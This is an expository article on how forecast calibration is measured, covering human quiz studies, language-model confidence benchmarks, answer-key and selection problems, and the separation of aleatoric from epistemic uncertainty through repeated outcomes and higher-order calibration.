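But the forecaster who says one in six is only recalling a fact about dice. He makes one judgement and repeats it 600 times, so the rolls show little more about him than asking him once for the chance of a six on a fair die. The forecasts of 50% and 83% also test some arithmetic. If he wrongly believed that a six comes up a quarter of the time, the rolls would show his error, but so would checking his answer against a textbook.

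To test how well a forecaster judges chances, a tester needs many cases where the forecaster has to work out the chance, such as 600 patients who might have a stroke. Each patient gives only one outcome, so the tester can draw a calibration curve by averaging over groups of patients, but can't see what the right forecast would have been for any particular patient. If the forecaster judges 600 facts instead, the tester can see the right forecast for each one.

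### Sampling error is the same for both

It would be wrong to conclude that facts give more precise results. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on n occasions and is calibrated. If the cases are independent, the observed frequency typically differs from 70% by the standard error,

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}.$$

When the true rate is 70%, the standard error of the observed frequency is 4.6 percentage points for 100 cases and 1.4 points for 1,000. The formula is the same whether the cases are separate events that each have a 70% chance or statements drawn at random from a large pool in which 70% are true. Either way, a tester will struggle to detect overconfidence of 5 points with 100 cases but has a good chance with 1,000.

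Test cases take less time to collect for facts than for chance. A program can ask a language model 1,000 factual questions in minutes. A meteorologist who makes one forecast a day, and says 70% on one day in ten, needs 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to collect 1,000 forecasts of 70%. Reaching the same precision would take even longer, because the weather on neighbouring days is related.

### General-knowledge quizzes

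Psychologists gathered most of the early evidence on calibration with quizzes. Lichtenstein and colleagues sort the questions by the number of alternatives they offer. With no alternatives, the tester asks "What is absinthe?" and then how likely the person's answer is to be correct. With one, she states that absinthe is a precious stone and asks for the probability that this is true. With two, she asks the person to choose between a precious stone and a liqueur and say how likely his choice is to be correct. In this last format, he should never give a probability below 50%, because he would then think the other option more likely, so the test covers only probabilities from 50% to 100%.

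The review's main finding is that people are generally poorly calibrated and overestimate how much they know in most tasks. They also act as if they could distinguish degrees of uncertainty much more finely than they can.

People are even worse calibrated when they estimate numerical quantities. The tester asks for a range, for example one where the true value has a 1% chance of being below the low end and a 1% chance of being above the high end. If a person were calibrated, 2% of true values would fall outside these ranges. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 50% did.

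Most of these results combine the answers of many people, because one person rarely answers enough questions to produce a stable calibration curve. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that combining answers can hide individual differences, since one person's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence, just as opposite errors can cancel inside a bin.

### The first tests on language models

Unlike human participants, language models don't tire, so a program can question the same model thousands of times. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tested GPT-3 this way on CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks such as addition, rounding and finding remainders. A program generated the questions and their answers. Some tasks were predictably harder for GPT-3 than others. For example, it was worse at multiplication than at addition, and worse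 still with longer numbers.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions to give an answer and then state its confidence, either as a number ("61%") or as a word ("medium"). For each type of question, they measured how often GPT-3 was right and used that percentage as the confidence it should state. They then tested it on two new sets of questions, one with several correct answers per question ("Name any prime number below 208") and one with multiplication and division.

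They compared the stated confidence with three alternatives: the probability GPT-3 assigned to the text of its own answer, the probability it assigned, also after training, to the word "True" placed after the answer, and a constant probability chosen to fit the training questions. Lower numbers are better.

| Source of the probability | Several correct answers: Brier score | Several correct answers: average gap | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Multiplication and division: average gap |
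| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated as a number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated numbers did best on the questions with several correct answers, although this was the harder change for calibration. GPT-3's median accuracy rose from 21% on the training tasks to 65% on these questions, so it had to become much more confident than it had learned to be. Its confidence rose, but not by enough. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers had an average gap more than twice as large as the constant's, but about the same Brier score. They must therefore have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, which a constant can't do. Lin and colleagues call the model moderately calibrated after the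 change of questions, which seems fair for the questions with several correct answers but generous for multiplication and division.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability it assigned to each letter, rather than asking it to state a probability. The letters matter because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. If it can write either "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", it divides its probability between the two, and neither figure measures its confidence in the fact.

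They tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters on large collections of exam-style and reasoning questions. The largest models were well calibrated in this format. Calibration improved with size, and also when the prompt included a few worked examples. But it got significantly worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above", as did accuracy. Models that had received further training from human feedback also looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest words. Calibration therefore depended partly on how the question was put, even though the facts stayed the same. (Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, which is a forecast about the model itself.)

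### Current models

More recent models still tend to be overconfident, though they differ greatly. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence in their preferred answers was 88%, but only 79% of those answers were right.

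Newer models haven't closed this gap. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models answering questions as agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated on the easier version of the questions, in which the evidence wasn't buried.

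*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a proof-based benchmark, reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and higher errors for the other models. When GPT-5.2 chose the highest confidence level, its error was only 0.008.

The best recent scores come from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Equal numbers of questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of exact words from books, and facts that the models had no way to know. One question in the last group is about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. Someone who guesses at random and always gives 25% as their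 confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 0.367.

One human volunteer took the same test, with internet access and a minute per question, and scored 0.105. The volunteer answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Giving 70.5% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer must have been very good at recognising which answers were guesses. The mix of questions made this easier, because some answers were obviously guesses, such as the colour of a kiosk the volunteer had never seen. One person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

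### Who chooses the questions

A tester who says "people are overconfident about facts" has to specify which facts. Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that a few misleading questions can spoil a test. For example, many people will confidently choose Ireland when asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. The researchers recommended using many questions as one protection against this.

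Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that the problem was much more general. In their theory, people who don't remember an answer rely on cues. To decide which of two West German cities is larger, a person might ask which has a football team in the top league. In 91% of all pairs where exactly one city had such a team, that city was the larger one. Someone who has learned how reliable the cue is will say she is 91% confident, and on a random selection of these pairs she will be right about that often.

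Quiz writers like questions that almost everyone gets wrong, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is), so their questions aren't a random sample. Suppose the football cue can be used on 100 pairs of cities and gives the wrong answer for nine. If a quiz writer keeps all nine and adds 21 of the other pairs, a person who relies on the cue will get 21 of 30 right, or 70%. Her 91% confidence will look 21 points too high, although it matches the cue's reliability across all 100 pairs.

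Gigerenzer and colleagues tested the calibration of 80 students at the University of Konstanz. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. On the general-knowledge questions, they showed the usual overconfidence, with an average confidence of 66.7% but only 52.9% of answers correct. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right 72.4% of the time on the general-knowledge questions and 90.8% of the time on the city pairs.

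The theory predicts that average overconfidence will disappear when the questions are a random sample from a familiar environment, and Gigerenzer and colleagues report that their experiments confirmed this. The theory still allows for some errors at 100% confidence, because people sometimes misremember. After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. Their estimates were off by about one on the ordinary quiz but about nine too low on the city pairs. They seem to have expected any quiz to be full of difficult questions.

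Selection probably isn't the whole explanation for overconfidence. Psychologists have long known of a *hard-easy effect*, in which people are most overconfident on difficult questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour the statistical explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it ends up too high on hard sets and too low on easy ones. Their models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, but mostly underconfident on easy science questions. The same pattern appeared on a task based on life tables. Selection of the kind that Gigerenzer and colleagues describe can't explain that result, because the researchers changed the difficulty without picking misleading questions.

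A model's measured calibration can vary widely between question sets. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked models for numerical confidence in their answers to three sets of factual questions. The calibration error of gpt-oss-120b was 0.56 on SimpleQA and about 0.31 on each of the other two sets. GPT-5-mini's error was lowest on SimpleQA, at 0.29, even though that set was much harder for it than NQ-Open (about 20% correct against nearly 60%). So a tester can't correct for the choice of questions just by adjusting for difficulty.

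Deliberately misleading questions have an even larger effect. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a model's response into separate claims and estimated a confidence for each. For GPT-4o, an older model, this gave a calibration error of 0.006 on ordinary trivia and 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions and false premises. The method's settings differed between the two sets, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference. But a simpler method's error was also higher on TruthfulQA, at 0.277 compared with 0.090 on the trivia.

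A calibration error on facts therefore depends on both the forecaster and the set of questions. The best remedy is to define a population first and then sample from it, as Gigerenzer and colleagues did with cities. This is easy for cities but much harder for facts in general, because nobody has a list of all facts.

### Answers seen in training

Michael and colleagues note that the answers to public question sets such as SciQ, the science quiz they used, were probably in the training data of the models they tested. Remembering an answer still counts as knowing it, but the test result can be misleading about how well calibrated a model is on new questions.

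Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answer on each of 1,000 questions, and it has memorised the answers to half of them. It gets all 500 of those right and 400 of the other 500. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But on the questions whose answers it hasn't memorised, it is right only 80% of the time, so it is overconfident by 10 points.

Testers can avoid this by writing new questions and keeping them private, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did, or by generating them with a program, as Lin and colleagues did for arithmetic. But outsiders can't inspect private questions for mistakes or bias, and generated questions only work in subjects where a program can also compute the answers.

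### Disputed answer keys

The argument for factual tests assumes that somebody can look up the answer. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, show how much work testing takes when nobody can. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It gave a probability of success for each one on 12 August 2026, then worked on them until 1 September. The model was forecasting its own success, not whether the conjectures were true, and no answer key existed for either.

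The researchers had to remove 13 of the 100 questions. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two that the model had solved itself while preparing the list. Three others turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions. The model answered the last two correctly as written, but only because the wording left out a condition that the original mathematicians intended.

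The model solved nine of the remaining 87 conjectures, or 10.3%, but its average forecast was 61.7%. If all 100 are counted, the figures are 13% and 62.4%, so the model was extremely overconfident with or without the disputed cases. Its forecasts were still somewhat informative, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

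Errors in the answer key matter more when the forecaster is nearly always right. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the questions in a quiz, and a forecaster who knows every answer says 100% each time. The tester will mark him right 97% of the time and conclude that he was overconfident, although all of the apparent calibration error comes from the key.

### Running out of errors

A forecaster who knows nearly everything also stops giving uncertain forecasts. The calibration curve then has many answers near 100% and almost none elsewhere, which undermines one of the main advantages of a factual test. GPT-5.6 Sol already states this level of confidence, though its accuracy is lower. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, on the version of the questions with buried evidence, only five of the model's 123 answers with a listed confidence had one below 90%. The audit could still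 measure overconfidence near the top of the scale because the model made many mistakes there.

Testing would be much harder if the model were right 99% of the time. It would make about 10 errors on 1,000 questions, and chance would typically shift that number by about three. The tester would have trouble telling this model from one that was right 99.5% of the time, which would make half as many errors. To see about 100 errors, she would need 10,000 questions and an answer key with far fewer than 100 mistakes.

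Very weak forecasters create the same problem at the other end of the scale. Lin and colleagues tested models smaller than GPT-3 on their arithmetic tasks, and these models answered so few questions correctly that stating 0% confidence in every answer would have been reasonably well calibrated.

Testers usually respond to a forecaster who knows too much by writing harder questions. But keeping only the questions that current models get wrong selects for misleading ones, as the quiz writer did with the cities. Questions about inaccessible facts, like the colour of the kiosk in Madrid, partly avoid this problem, though the strongest models stated 25% confidence in their guesses and were right far more often than that. Chance events stay uncertain however much a forecaster knows, so even someone who had memorised every encyclopedia would still have to give a one in six chance to any given number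 on the next roll of a fair die.

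## What does an ordinary calibration score miss, and what do repeated outcomes add?

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on chance events and still be wrong about the chance of every one of them. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray scan whether a doctor will say that the bone needs a cast. Suppose the model gives a large group of scans a 50% chance. Every scan might be ambiguous, with half of all doctors in favour of a cast. Or half the scans might clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart.

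The true chance for a scan is the share of doctors who would say "cast". If every scan is ambiguous, the true chance is always 50%, so the model's uncertainty is aleatoric and a better model couldn't improve on 50%. If every scan is clear-cut, the true chance is either 0% or 100%, so the uncertainty is epistemic and a better model could remove it.

An ordinary calibration test uses single-outcome data, which here means one doctor's verdict on each scan. About half the verdicts will be "cast" whether a group's scans are ambiguous or clear-cut, so the model is calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.25 either way. If the tester picks scans at random and never repeats one, each verdict in either group has a 50% chance of being "cast", independently of the others. The two sets of verdicts then have the same distribution, so the tester can't tell the groups apart using any statistic calculated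 from them.

All that single-outcome data can show about such a group is its average true chance, p̄. This fixes the total variance of the outcomes, which is the sum of two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the average outcome noise. The epistemic part is the variance of the scans' true chances. If a forecaster gives every scan the same probability p̄, this variance is also the average squared difference between the forecast and the true chance. An ordinary calibration test measures only the sum of the two parts.

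A better model can sometimes show that part of the sum is epistemic. Suppose a second model splits the group in half, gives one half 90% and the other 10%, and turns out to be calibrated on both. The true chances then have a variance of at least 0.4² = 0.16, so at least 0.16 of the first model's 0.25 was epistemic. If nobody finds such a split, the scans may be ambiguous, or the second model may be missing something that doctors see. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) notes that a lower bound on the error from lumping different cases together can be estimated, but an upper bound is difficult to find.

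### The "uncertainty" in Murphy's decomposition

Meteorologists have a well-known way to split the Brier score, and one of its terms is called "uncertainty". The meteorologist Allan Murphy published it in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). For yes-or-no events grouped by stated probability, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (q_g - o_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (o_g - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

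Here w is a group's share of the forecasts, q is its stated probability, o is its observed frequency, and ō is the base rate. Reliability is a squared version of the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when observed frequencies differ widely between groups, and higher resolution lowers the score.

For the invented record of 1,000 forecasts in the first section, reliability is 0.010, resolution is 0.0435 and uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The Brier score is therefore 0.010 − 0.0435 + 0.2475 = 0.214, as before.

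Murphy's abstract describes the last term as the uncertainty inherent in the events, and defines it as the score for the sample relative frequencies. Someone who always stated the base rate would get this score. It depends only on how often the events happened, so it is 0.25 both for a thousand fair coins tossed tomorrow and for a thousand coins already tossed and covered, half of them heads up, even though the covered coins have no outcome noise. Murphy's term is also 0.25 for both groups of X-ray scans.

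Subtracting resolution from uncertainty gets closer to the aleatoric part. In the invented record this leaves 0.204, the average variance of the outcomes within the forecaster's five groups. But each group could still mix events with different true chances, so 0.204 is an upper limit on the aleatoric part (apart from sampling error), which could be as low as zero.

Splitting the expected score into outcome noise and forecast error separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) gives the same split for proper scoring rules in general. But calculating the two parts requires the true probability of the outcome in each case, which Murphy's formula doesn't use and data with only one outcome per case don't provide.

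### Asking the forecaster for more than one number

The X-ray model could distinguish the two kinds of 50% with a **second-order prediction**, which gives the probability of each possible value of the true chance. For the ambiguous scans, the correct second-order prediction puts all its weight on 50%. For the clear-cut scans, it puts half its weight on 0% and half on 100%. Both average to 50%, so they give the same ordinary forecast.

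Several machine learning methods train a model to make second-order predictions from single outcomes. They score the prediction by averaging an ordinary score over it. With the Brier score, a prediction Q gets

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = (\bar p - y)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_Q(p),$$

where y is the outcome and p̄ is now the average of Q. The variance term penalises any spread, so the model always does best by claiming to be certain of the chance. Suppose that the average is 50%. Putting all the weight on 50% scores 0.25, spreading it evenly from 0% to 100% scores 0.33, and splitting it between 0% and 100% scores 0.5. This order is the same whatever the true chances are.

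Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that this happens for any convex score, including the Brier and logarithmic scores. They set two modest requirements: a learner's epistemic uncertainty should tend to fall as it sees more data, and with unlimited data the learner should become certain of the true chance. The averaged score fails the first requirement because the best prediction is a single point regardless of the amount of data. For example, a learner that sees a coin land heads once gets the best score by being certain that the coin always lands heads.

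Some methods discourage false certainty by penalizing departures from a flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues proved that a sufficiently small penalty still results in false certainty, and that too large a penalty keeps the learner uncertain even with unlimited data. They acknowledge that their proofs might not cover some penalties in between.

They also simulated a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. The table shows the uncertainty of the best second-order prediction in bits, where 0 means certainty and about 10 means a flat distribution. The last row shows roughly what Bayes' rule gives a learner that starts with a flat distribution, and is not from their simulation.

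| Weight of the penalty | Fair coin, 1,000 tosses | Fair coin, 100,000 tosses | 5% coin, 1,000 tosses | 5% coin, 100,000 tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Bayes' rule | 6.0 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

At the larger weights, the uncertainty falls with more tosses, but someone has to choose the weight. A weight of 0.5 nearly matches Bayes' rule for the fair coin but is too high for the 5% coin, where 0.1 works better. The right weight therefore depends on the coin's chance of heads, which the learner is trying to find out.

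In a follow-up, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that there seems to be no score of any kind that rewards honest second-order predictions in the way that proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities. A short calculation explains why. Suppose a forecaster's honest second-order belief has average p̄, and she considers reporting some prediction R. Her expected score is

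$$\bar p \, L(R, 1) + (1-\bar p)\, L(R, 0),$$

where L is the score for each outcome. Only the average of her belief appears in this formula. So a forecaster who is sure that every scan is at 50% and one who thinks that each is at 0% or 100% have exactly the same reasons to report R, and no score can make each of them strictly prefer her own honest answer.

This result applies to scores that compare each prediction with a single outcome. A Bayesian learner can still have a sensible second-order belief, but part of that belief depends on the learner's starting assumptions, and single-outcome data can't be used to check that part.

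### A second doctor's verdict

The X-ray puzzle becomes easy if two doctors read each scan independently. If a scan has a true chance p of being read as "cast", the doctors disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because either one can be the one who says "cast". They will disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear-cut ones. Twenty scans can be enough to tell the two groups apart, because 20 ambiguous scans would produce no disagreements only about once in a million tries.

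The same method works for mixed groups. Suppose the true chance is 20% for half the scans and 80% for the other half. The doctors disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the scans in each half. Half the disagreement rate is the average of p(1 − p), so the aleatoric part is 0.16. The total variance is still 0.25, which leaves 0.09 for the epistemic part.

| True chances in the group | "Cast" verdicts | Pairs that disagree | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
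| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half 20%, half 80% | 50% | 32% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Half 0%, half 100% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |

With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the 32% is about 1.5 percentage points, so the aleatoric part is known to within about 0.007.

Two outcomes per case also let a tester measure a forecaster's error without knowing any true chance. If the forecast is q and the two outcomes are y₁ and y₂, coded 1 or 0, she calculates (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) for each case. The outcomes are independent once the true chance is fixed, so the expected value of this product is

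$$\mathbb{E}[(y_1-q)(y_2-q)] = (p-q)^2.$$

Suppose the forecast is 50% for a scan whose true probability is 80%. The product of the two doctors' differences from the forecast is 0.25 when they agree (68% of the time) and −0.25 when they disagree (32%). Its expected value is 0.25 × (0.68 − 0.32) = 0.09, which equals (0.8 − 0.5)². The Brier score squares one outcome's difference from the forecast, which gives 0.25 here because it includes the outcome noise. A single product provides almost no information about its own scan, so the tester still has to average over many scans.

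### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson and colleagues trained models to estimate their own epistemic uncertainty by predicting pairs of independent responses to the same question. Their idea is that a student who doesn't know an answer can improve her guess by looking at someone else's, whereas an expert gains nothing by looking. The model predicts the first response, then predicts the second with the first as input. The more the first response changes its prediction, the greater its epistemic uncertainty about the true probabilities.

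Suppose a model gives a response probability a at first, and probability b after seeing that response once. The estimated epistemic variance is then a(b − a). In the group with chances of 20% and 80%, a calibrated model starts at 50% for "cast". After seeing one "cast" verdict, it should move to 68%, as the forecaster with the unknown coin did after one head. Its epistemic variance is then 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.50) = 0.09, which matches the table. For the ambiguous scans, it stays at 50%, so the variance is zero.

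Johnson and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when it is *second-order calibrated*, meaning that it gives the correct average and variance of the true chances among cases it doesn't distinguish. If that variance is v, the true chance is within √(v/0.05) of the forecast for at least 95% of cases. When v is 0.0005, the range is 10 percentage points either way. When v is 0.09, it is 134 points either way, which rules out nothing. The guarantee is useful only when epistemic uncertainty is already small.

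They also give a version for models that aren't calibrated. It widens the ranges where needed, using the products from the previous subsection, calculated on a separate set of pairs.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of things like trucks, deer and airplanes. At least 50 people had sorted each image into one of ten categories, and the models had to predict what share of people chose each category. The researchers first trained the models on a related set with three labels per image, then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and half for testing. They also made a harder version, with extra categories and scrambled pixels in the middle of each image.

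The table compares the average epistemic variance that each method stated with the average squared distance between its forecasts and the annotators' actual shares.

| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | Stated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best pair-trained model | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
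| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Network that treats all uncertainty as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

An ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the predictions of separately trained networks differ. Because the networks in this ensemble mostly made the same mistakes, its estimated variance was the same on both versions even though its actual error nearly tripled. Its ordinary calibration error was also about the same on both (0.03), so that measure wouldn't have revealed the problem. Evidential deep learning, which trains second-order predictions with a penalised score of the kind that Bengs and colleagues criticise, had by far the largest gap on the standard version.

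Pair prediction also works on text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", which have many true answers ("That's an even number", "It is spelled S I X"). An answer can have a low probability because the model is uncertain about the digit or because there are many ways to describe it. To separate these two causes, they divide the answer's probability by its probability when the model's input also includes the same answer from someone else. If the model assigns equal probability to all ten digits, adding "That is the number 6" to the input makes that answer ten times as probable. The ratio is 0.1, which is also the probability that the statement is true.

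For a calibrated model, one minus this ratio is an upper limit on the average rate of false answers. In the experiment, the actual rates were generally slightly below the limit. But the ratio was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and malformed answers occasionally gave values of 10,000 or more. Calibration is evidently much harder to achieve over all possible pairs of sentences than over pairs of labels.

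### Higher-order calibration

Pairs give the average and variance of the true chances in a group, but many different groups share the same average and variance. The group of scans at 20% and 80%, for example, matches a group in which 64% of scans are at 50%, 18% are at 0% and 18% are at 100%. In both groups, two doctors disagree on 32% of scans, and three doctors all agree on 52%. Four doctors are enough to tell the groups apart, because all four agree on 41% of scans in the first group and 44% in the second. The difference matters to a hospital because 36% of the scans in the second group have an obvious answer that the model is missing.

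Ahdritz and colleagues therefore ask for a match with the whole distribution. A model has **higher-order calibration** if, among all cases that get the same second-order prediction, the actual spread of true chances matches the predicted spread. If it says "half at 20%, half at 80%" for 1,000 scans, 500 of them should have a true chance of 20% and 500 should have 80%. In symbols, for every prediction Q and every set S of possible chances,

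$$P\big(p(X) \in S \mid \text{prediction} = Q\big) = Q(S),$$

where p(X) is the true chance for case X.

Their main theorem says that such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average. For any concave measure of uncertainty G, such as entropy or p(1 − p),

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}[G(p)] = \mathbb{E}\big[G(p(X)) \mid \text{prediction} = Q\big].$$

The left side is the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the right side is the actual average among the cases. They are equal because identical distributions have the same average. The epistemic part is also correct, and measures how far the true chances in the group lie from their mean. These guarantees apply to groups, so in the 20%–80% example, the model still can't distinguish the scans with a 20% chance from those with an 80% chance.

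Conversely, a model whose estimates are correct for every concave measure of uncertainty must have higher-order calibration. Checking only the usual measures isn't enough, because they ignore which label gets which probability. A model could assign probability 1 to "deer" for every truck and to "truck" for every deer, and if the annotators were unanimous, its estimate of zero aleatoric uncertainty would still be correct.

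Testing the definition directly would require the true chances. Ahdritz and colleagues relax it to *k-th order calibration*, which needs k independent outcomes for each case. The model predicts how often each combination of k outcomes will occur, and the tester compares this with the combinations she observes. With k = 1, this is ordinary calibration. With k = 2, it is the pair calibration that Johnson and colleagues studied, and as k grows it approaches full higher-order calibration. If the error at order k is ε, the higher-order error is at most

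$$\varepsilon + \frac{\text{number of labels}}{2\sqrt{k}}.$$

The extra term shrinks slowly. With k yes-or-no labels per scan, it is 1/√k, on a scale where a one-percentage-point difference in the chance counts as 0.02. If 100 doctors label each scan, the term equals five percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take 2,500 doctors.

Observing k outcomes per case determines the first k moments of the true chances (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ). The average of p(1 − p) depends only on the first two moments, so two outcomes per case are enough for the split in the X-ray table. Entropy isn't a polynomial in p, so estimating it accurately requires more outcomes per case.

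More outcomes per case also mean more possible combinations, and the tester needs enough cases to estimate how common each one is. The order of the outcomes doesn't matter, so yes-or-no labels with k outcomes per case give only k + 1 combinations. For ten labels and ten outcomes, the more exact formula from Ahdritz and colleagues gives 92,378. They also describe the data needed as growing with (number of labels)^k, which would be 10 billion in the same example. Their guarantees require far more data than a typical test would need. To estimate the average of 4p(1 − p) to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their bound requires about 74,000 pairs in each group, while the ordinary margin of error for a disagreement rate suggests fewer than 400.

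### More labels per image

Ahdritz and colleagues also tested their method on CIFAR-10H. They sorted the images into 100 groups by the category an ordinary trained network rated most probable and the probability it gave that category. For each image in one half of the data, they drew k of the annotators' labels and recorded the share of each category. All the recorded shares in a group together became the model's second-order prediction for every image in that group. On the other half, they compared the predicted aleatoric uncertainty, measured as entropy, with the actual average.

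| Labels per image | Average error in aleatoric uncertainty |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.026 |

An ensemble had an error of 0.308, about the same as the method with two labels. The network's accuracy stayed at about 91% because the extra labels changed only its uncertainty estimates.

The error is large at two labels, despite the result that pairs are enough, partly because entropy needs more than pairs and partly because the method treats the recorded shares of labels as true chances. An image on which two annotators happen to agree therefore looks completely unambiguous. With k yes-or-no labels per image, the estimated average of p(1 − p) is expected to be 1 − 1/k times the true value, or half of it for pairs. A tester who wants only that average can avoid the problem by using the disagreement rate.

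The error at 50 labels makes the method look better than it is for a different reason. The researchers calculated the "true chance" for each image from its 50 or more annotations, so a prediction built from 50 labels per image uses nearly as many labels as the "true chance" itself. The result shows that the method reproduces the spread of opinion in a sample of about 50 people, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method predicts what a much larger population would choose.

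The images with the highest proportion of epistemic uncertainty were mostly easy for people but unusual, such as close crops or objects seen from odd angles. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty, as a proportion, were mostly blurry or ambiguous, but they included a clear picture of a cat in someone's arms that annotators disagreed about for no obvious reason. The distinction is useful to a developer because more training might help with the first kind of image but not the second.

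FER+ is a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, and ten people labelled each one with an emotion. On this set, the error fell from 0.615 with one label to 0.349 with two and 0.041 with ten. Training a network to predict the combinations directly gave a larger error there, 0.355 even with four labels, compared with 0.139 for the grouping method. The two methods may sort the faces into different groups, so the comparison isn't exact.

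### Testing a stated spread or range

Repeated outcomes are hard to collect, so a test of second-order predictions that needed only one outcome per case would be useful. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes such a test, the Expected Epistemic Calibration Error. It compares the average of each second-order prediction with the observed frequency of the outcome among all cases given that prediction.

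Hoarau's test is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model's average forecast is 70% for each of 200 cases, with a narrow spread around that average for 100 of them and a wide spread for the other 100. If 80 of the narrow-spread cases and 60 of the wide-spread cases come true, ordinary calibration shows no error, because 140 of 200 is 70%. Hoarau's test checks the two groups separately and shows a gap of 10 percentage points in each. Hoarau reports that methods with similar predictive performance differ substantially on this measure.

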